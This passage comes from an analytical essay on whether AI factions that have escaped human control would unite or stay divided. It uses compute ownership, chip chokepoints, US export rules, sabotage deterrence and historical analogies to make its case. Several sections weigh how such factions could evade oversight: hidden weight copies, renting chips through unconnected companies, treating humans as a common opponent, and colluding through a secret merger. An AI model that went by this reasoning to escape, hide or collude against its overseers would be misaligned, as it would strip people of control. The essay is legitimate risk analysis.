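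Both calculations leave out a lot. The ownership figures exclude smuggled chips, which Epoch AI estimates at between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents through 2025. The middle estimate of 660,000 would be about a third of China's compute. Errors of this size would not change the overall result by location, since moving ten percentage points from the United States to China would still leave the index at 0.42.

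A more serious omission is who uses the chips. Epoch AI thinks most AI compute probably does not go to the leading developers, and much of Google's and Meta's runs advertising and recommendation systems. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates use, but only for five developers. An AI faction's share could differ from any developer's, since one faction might have copies running in all five companies' data centres, or several might share a single building. No dataset would show either arrangement.

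### A core that needs constant renewal

A ruler who took the Central Plain could expect it to be just as productive a century later. Chips lose importance much faster because the world's AI compute is growing so quickly. According to Stanford HAI, it has grown 3.3-fold a year since 2022, to 17.1 million H100-equivalents. At that rate, about 70 percent of it is less than a year old.

Suppose a faction captured every AI chip in the world but could get no new ones, while its rivals received all later production. It would have 30 percent of the total after a year and 9 percent after two. Control of new chips therefore matters more than control of existing ones, unless the faction can win within months.

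Chip production has several chokepoints, which are suppliers, facilities or links that many parties depend on and cannot quickly replace. The Taiwanese company TSMC makes almost every leading AI chip. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Components* tracks three critical inputs. TSMC supplies two of them, advanced silicon wafers and the packaging that joins processors to memory. The third is high-bandwidth memory, which feeds data to the processors. CNAS's *American AI Companies Can’t Get Enough Chips* (2026) calls chip production a binding constraint on the growth of compute and says new manufacturing capacity takes years to build.

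Edward Fishman argues in *Foreign Affairs* that a country needs a near monopoly to control a chokepoint, because customers of a market leader can otherwise go elsewhere. He puts Nvidia's share of the AI chip market at more than 85 percent. Stanford HAI puts Nvidia's share of total compute at just over 60 percent, probably lower because Google and Amazon design chips for themselves. Network World's *Google owns the most AI compute, and it built it its way* (2026) reports that Google became the largest owner of compute largely without Nvidia, mainly by using its own chips. By Fishman's standard, Nvidia is therefore a weaker chokepoint than TSMC, because most of Nvidia's competitors also need TSMC.

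Electricity is a more local chokepoint. In January 2026 the world's AI chips needed more than 10 gigawatts, roughly twice what New York City uses, according to The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* (2026). *Trends in AI Supercomputers* projects that a single system could need 9 gigawatts by 2030. A faction could hardly hide such a site, and a grid operator could disconnect it. But many companies in many countries generate electricity, so nobody could cut off every faction this way.

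Different countries control the chokepoints in chipmaking. Taiwan has the leading factories, the Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the most advanced machines for printing circuits, and South Korean companies make most of the memory. China refines about 90 percent of the world's rare earths, according to Fishman. Any of these countries could disrupt the supply of chips, but none could make the best ones alone. This is a reason to expect several powers to survive. It also makes compute different from farmland on the Central Plain, where one conqueror could own everything needed to grow grain.

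However, Epoch AI estimates that China is 2.7 times as exposed as the United States to disruptions in the semiconductor supply. It expects Huawei, the main Chinese maker of AI chips, to produce less than 4 percent as much compute as Nvidia in 2026, and perhaps 1 percent by 2028 if Huawei can't get foreign memory.

### Why networks form hubs

The concentration of compute may not be accidental, and it may last. Farrell and Newman (2019), in *Weaponised interdependence*, argue that global networks tend towards a few hubs and stay that way. New members prefer to connect to whoever already has many connections. Many services also become more useful as more people join them. Those at the centre learn more than the rest, which attracts still more partners.

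These tendencies lead to a monopoly only if they draw newcomers to the larger hub more than in proportion to its share of users. Suppose one hub has 60 percent of users and another has 40. If each newcomer joins a hub with a probability equal to its share, the larger hub gets 60 percent of newcomers, and on average its share stays the same. If a hub's appeal instead rises with the square of its share, the larger one gets 69 percent of newcomers, and by the time it has 90 percent of users it gets 99 percent.

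SWIFT, the messaging system banks use to arrange international payments, seems to have had this stronger kind of growth. In the 1970s an American bank was developing its own system, and its competitors worried about depending on a rival's system. A group of European and American banks therefore built SWIFT as a cooperative. It became a hub that nobody could easily leave, growing from about 500 firms in 22 countries in 1977 to some 11,000 institutions in more than 200 countries by 2016.

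The internet followed a similar course, though its designers meant it to have no centre. About 97 percent of intercontinental traffic goes through roughly 300 undersea cables. In 2008 a ship's anchor cut two of them near Egypt and shut down much of the internet in the Middle East and South Asia.

A state that controls a hub can watch what passes through it, which Farrell and Newman call the panopticon effect, and exclude others from it, which they call the chokepoint effect. The state needs legal or physical authority over the hub and domestic laws that let it use that authority. With its European allies, the United States could monitor SWIFT and cut countries off from it. It could monitor the internet without allied help, but it had no domestic institutions for cutting other countries off.

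A company that rents compute to an AI faction would be in a similar position. It could see how many chips the faction was using and when, and could switch them off. Encryption could hide some of what the faction was computing, but the company would still know the faction was there.

The political scientists Robert Keohane and Joseph Nye expected that networks would have several hubs and become less unequal over time. History gives them some support. Britain had a near monopoly on international communications before the First World War, and Germany responded by developing wireless. In Programmable Mutter's *The twilight of tech unilateralism*, Farrell writes that he and Newman now think the United States must adapt to a world in which other powers also hold chokepoints. Networks may therefore concentrate control without giving one power every hub.

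### Shared damage and selective exclusion

Nye also argued that countries with entangled economies and information systems are less likely to attack each other, because an attack may also harm the attacker. AI factions that used the same cables, cloud companies and power stations would have a similar reason for restraint. The strength of that reason would depend on how evenly they shared the damage.

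Suppose a strong faction has 60 units of resources and a weak one has 40, and each faction's chance of winning equals its share of the total.

| What happens | Strong faction | Weak faction | Strong faction's chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 60 | 40 | 60% |
| An attack destroys a facility that supplies half of each | 30 | 20 | 60% |
| An attack destroys a facility that the weak faction needs more | 50 | 10 | 83% |
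| The strong faction holds the hub and excludes the weak one | 60 | 20 | 75% |
| An attack destroys a facility that the strong faction needs more | 20 | 30 | 40% |

In the second row, both factions lose half their resources and neither becomes more likely to win, so neither has a good reason to attack. Entanglement doesn't protect the facility this way when one side depends on it more than the other. The weak faction could take the lead by destroying a facility that mostly serves its rival.

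A faction that controls a hub can shut out its rival and lose nothing itself, which serves it better than destroying the hub. Shared infrastructure therefore discourages attacks mainly when nobody controls it, or when its owner is neutral and wants to keep both factions as customers. If one faction controls it, sharing leaves the others vulnerable to being cut off.

Exclusion hurts a hub's holder in the long term, because customers who fear it will look for alternatives, as Germany did. But leaving SWIFT is hard, since a bank would have to persuade its partners to leave with it, and building a replacement for TSMC would take years. A hub's holder may therefore be tempted to use its power once, at a decisive moment, instead of making small threats that warn everyone.

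### Controlling chips in other countries

A US rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 shows how a hub can give a government power over data centres it does not own. The US had restricted exports of advanced chips to China, but Chinese companies could still rent such chips over the internet from data centres elsewhere. The Commerce Department bureau that issued the rule said its purpose was to close that route (BIS, 2026).

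Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access and Advanced IC Design* (2026), a law firm's summary, explains how the rule works. A company needs a licence to export or transfer advanced chips anywhere in the world if it knows they will go into a data centre that provides "significant" compute to companies with headquarters in China or other countries under a US arms embargo. The threshold for "significant" is 12 million units of total processing performance, a measure of a chip's speed. An H100 scores about 15,800, so roughly 760 H100s would reach the threshold. Several linked data centres count as one.

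The restriction stays in force after the chip is first sold. It covers a later change of customer, even when whoever has the chip took no part in the original sale, and it still applies if the chip is put into a foreign-made machine. Data centres that already served such customers have 90 days to get a licence or "face future export restrictions."

That threat explains why a data-centre owner in Malaysia, for example, might obey a government that has no police there, since the owner wants to buy chips next year. Total compute is growing 3.3-fold a year, so an owner that missed a year of purchases would lose 70 percent of its share of the world's compute.

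This kind of control has limits. The licence requirement applies only if the exporter knows how the chips will be used, and buyers can lie. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, but Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China, a gap that Epoch AI considers consistent with smuggling. The rule also identifies customers by the location of their headquarters. An AI faction has no headquarters, and it could rent chips through companies with no apparent connection to it.

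The same rule formally abolished an earlier category of US export controls on model weights, which the government had already said it would not enforce. The government has in effect chosen to control the asset that only one party can use at a time.

### Deterrence by sabotage

Chokepoints mostly help whoever is ahead. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) describe how those behind could respond. They expect that if one state tried to dominate the others by building superintelligence, meaning AI vastly better than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks, its rivals would sabotage the project through anything from covert cyberattacks to physical strikes on data centres. Knowing this, each state would hold back. They call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction, and believe it already describes the situation between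 the leading AI powers.

They also propose that states make the arrangement safer by agreeing on which projects are threatening, building data centres away from cities so that a strike would kill fewer people, and allowing inspections.

Sabotage would have an advantage over the alliances that failed against Qin, because any capable rival could carry it out alone. A leader would have to buy off or disable every such rival to prevent it.

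Each rival would first have to notice the threat. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) argues that states would find it harder to follow one another's progress than the proposal assumes. Satellites can spot a data centre but not a better training method. Faster AI research would also weaken the deterrent, even if spying did not become any harder. Suppose that each month rivals have a 20 percent chance of recognising a decisive project and, if they do, a 50 percent chance of stopping it. The project then has a 90 percent chance of surviving each month, so it has a 28 percent chance of finishing if it takes twelve months and a 73 percent chance if it takes three.

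Mistakes in the other direction are dangerous too, because a state might bomb a harmless project. In *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, Oscar Delaney breaks the argument into three claims and examines each separately. This is useful because a conclusion that depends on three plausible claims can still be unreliable. If the claims were independent and each had an 80 percent chance of being true, the chance that all three were true would be only about 51 percent.

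Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, reply that no superpower would stay passive while a rival turned its lead in AI into a permanent advantage. They think states will be tempted to sabotage rivals anyway, and that the right measures could turn this temptation into stable deterrence. Their reply is persuasive about motives but less persuasive about stability, since a state determined to stop its rival can still find out too late.

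The proposal concerns states and would only partly fit AI factions. Factions that needed huge data centres for training would be vulnerable to attack, because rivals could find those data centres. But a strike would not destroy copies of the weights hidden elsewhere, so it would delay a faction without eliminating it. Factions that trained in the same data centres could not sabotage each other without harming themselves.

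### Humans as a common opponent

A common threat from one side, the steppe, may have pushed Chinese states together. For AI factions that had escaped human control, the nearest equivalent would be humans trying to regain it. They would still run the power stations, guard the data centres and make the chips, so they could threaten every faction at once. With 72 percent of compute in one country, most factions would face the same government.

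A faction might also expect people to stop distinguishing between AI systems after a serious incident. A pause like the one Buterin proposed, which would stop all industrial AI chips or none, would give every faction the same reason to prevent it.

The comparison fails if humans are divided. A faction with computers in several countries would face several governments with different aims, much as Charlemagne's successors faced Vikings, Magyars and Muslims. Humans could also be allies. A faction losing to a rival could tell people where the rival's copies were and ask for compute and legal protection in return.

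The Song dynasty tried something similar in 1120, when it allied with the Jurchen, a people from Manchuria, against its old rival the Liao. The Jurchen destroyed the Liao by 1125 and then took northern China from the Song. An AI faction that helped humans defeat its rival could likewise become their next target, but it might still help if the rival was more dangerous than the humans.

A common opponent therefore pushes factions together only if they expect humans to treat them alike and do not expect to gain by defecting. Even then, they could ally without becoming one power.

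### Copying and unequal compute

In Hoffman's tournament, rivals keep competing only while their costs stay fairly close, and copying weapons helps keep them evenly matched. Open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, similarly help keep AI rivals evenly matched. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reports that since January 2026 these models have trailed the best closed models by about four months, a gap in ability similar to the one between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5.

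Whether four months is a small gap depends on how fast the leaders are improving. If some measure of ability doubles every year, a rival four months behind is at 79 percent of the leader's level, but if it doubles every three months, the rival is at 40 percent. If progress speeds up, rivals could therefore lose parity even while copying as quickly as before.

Copying also depends on what the leader allows. European kings could not stop gunmakers from moving abroad or enemies from picking up muskets on a battlefield, but an AI developer can stop publishing its weights, and a faction at war surely would. Its rivals would then have to steal the weights or learn from its models' outputs.

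Even if factions could copy each other's models perfectly, they would still have unequal compute. Suppose one faction held all the compute in the United States and another all the compute in China, and both ran identical models. If strength were proportional to compute, the first would win 88 percent of decisive wars. Equal weapons helped Europe's kings stay independent partly because several of them could also raise large armies. Japan's warlords also had similar guns, but one family still ended up ruling the country.

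Having a similar model would help a weaker faction more if intelligence could substitute for compute, for example if the model could find a flaw that let the faction disable the larger side. But the larger side could run more copies of its own model to look for flaws, and would probably find most of them first.

### Officials who are copies of the ruler

Many empires stopped growing because they could not govern what they conquered. A king who sent a governor to a distant province had to worry that the man would keep the taxes or declare independence.

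An AI faction could put a copy of itself in charge of each data centre it captures. The copies would start with the same goals and knowledge, and they would have no families or estates to enrich. Suppose the faction captures ten data centres that each supply 100 units of compute, and guarding and running each one takes 90. The faction gains 100 units in total. If copies can do the same work using 5 units per site, it gains 950. Each victory would then contribute much more to the next one, as Qin's victories did once it could turn captured land into taxpaying counties.

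This may be the strongest reason to expect AI factions to unite more easily than kingdoms did, but it is not decisive. Territory that is easy to govern is easier to keep, but a conqueror still has to take it first. In the fractured-land simulation, Europe stayed divided even when conquered land could not break away.

Copies might not stay loyal either. They would have different experiences, and if they kept learning, their goals could drift apart. A faction could prevent this by resetting them often, but then they would learn less about the places they ran. An enemy that found a way to manipulate one copy could use it on all of them, so the faction might lose everything in a day, whereas a king whose governor took bribes lost one province.

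A copy also can't replace a failed electrical transformer or keep soldiers out of the building. Until robots can do that work, a conquering faction would need people on site, and they could betray it as people have betrayed earlier conquerors.

### Merger by agreement

Factions might also unite without fighting. In one of the two endings of *AI 2027*, a scenario that Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues published in 2025, the leading American and Chinese AI systems negotiate. They agree to replace themselves with a jointly designed successor whose goals are a compromise between theirs. The American and Chinese governments believe they have a peace treaty, but the AI systems made the deal to serve their own goals, and the successor later kills nearly everyone.

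Rivals have a reason to bargain because war wastes resources. Suppose two factions hold 60 and 40 units of compute, and each would win a war with a probability equal to its share. The war would destroy 30 units, and the winner would take the remaining 70. On average, the stronger faction would end up with 0.6 × 70, or 42 units, and the weaker with 28. Both would do better if they merged and gave their goals weights of 60 and 40. Any division of the original 100 units that gave the stronger faction between 42 and 72 would be better for both than fighting.

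Medieval kings could have made the same calculation, and they still fought. One reason is that a king who gave up his army could not trust his rival to keep his word, and the rival could not reveal his thoughts to show that he was sincere. AI systems might be able to solve this problem by handing over their weights, building the successor jointly, testing it together and running it on hardware that both had inspected.

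Nobody can yet reliably read a model's goals from its weights, so handing over the weights would not reliably prove those goals to a rival. A faction could also show its rival one model while keeping another in reserve. To rule that out, each faction would have to search every data centre the other might have, including any rented under false names, and allowing the same search in return would expose its own defences.

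A treaty that left each side with its own compute would avoid most of the losses of war and require less trust than a merger. It would probably suit two factions of similar strength better, at least until one of them expected to fall behind. A faction that expects to decline has a reason to merge early, while its goals would still get substantial weight, but a rising faction has a reason to wait.

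With three or more factions, a merger can work for or against polycentrism. If the shares are 40, 30 and 30 percent, the two smaller factions could merge to hold off the largest. They would then have 60 percent, and the faction with 40 percent would have to join them or face a stronger opponent than the one they had merged to resist.

Two factions that merged but kept their old weights and their own data centres could separate again, as Charles V's lands did. To make the union permanent, they would have to delete the old models and pool the hardware, but neither could be sure that the other had deleted every copy.
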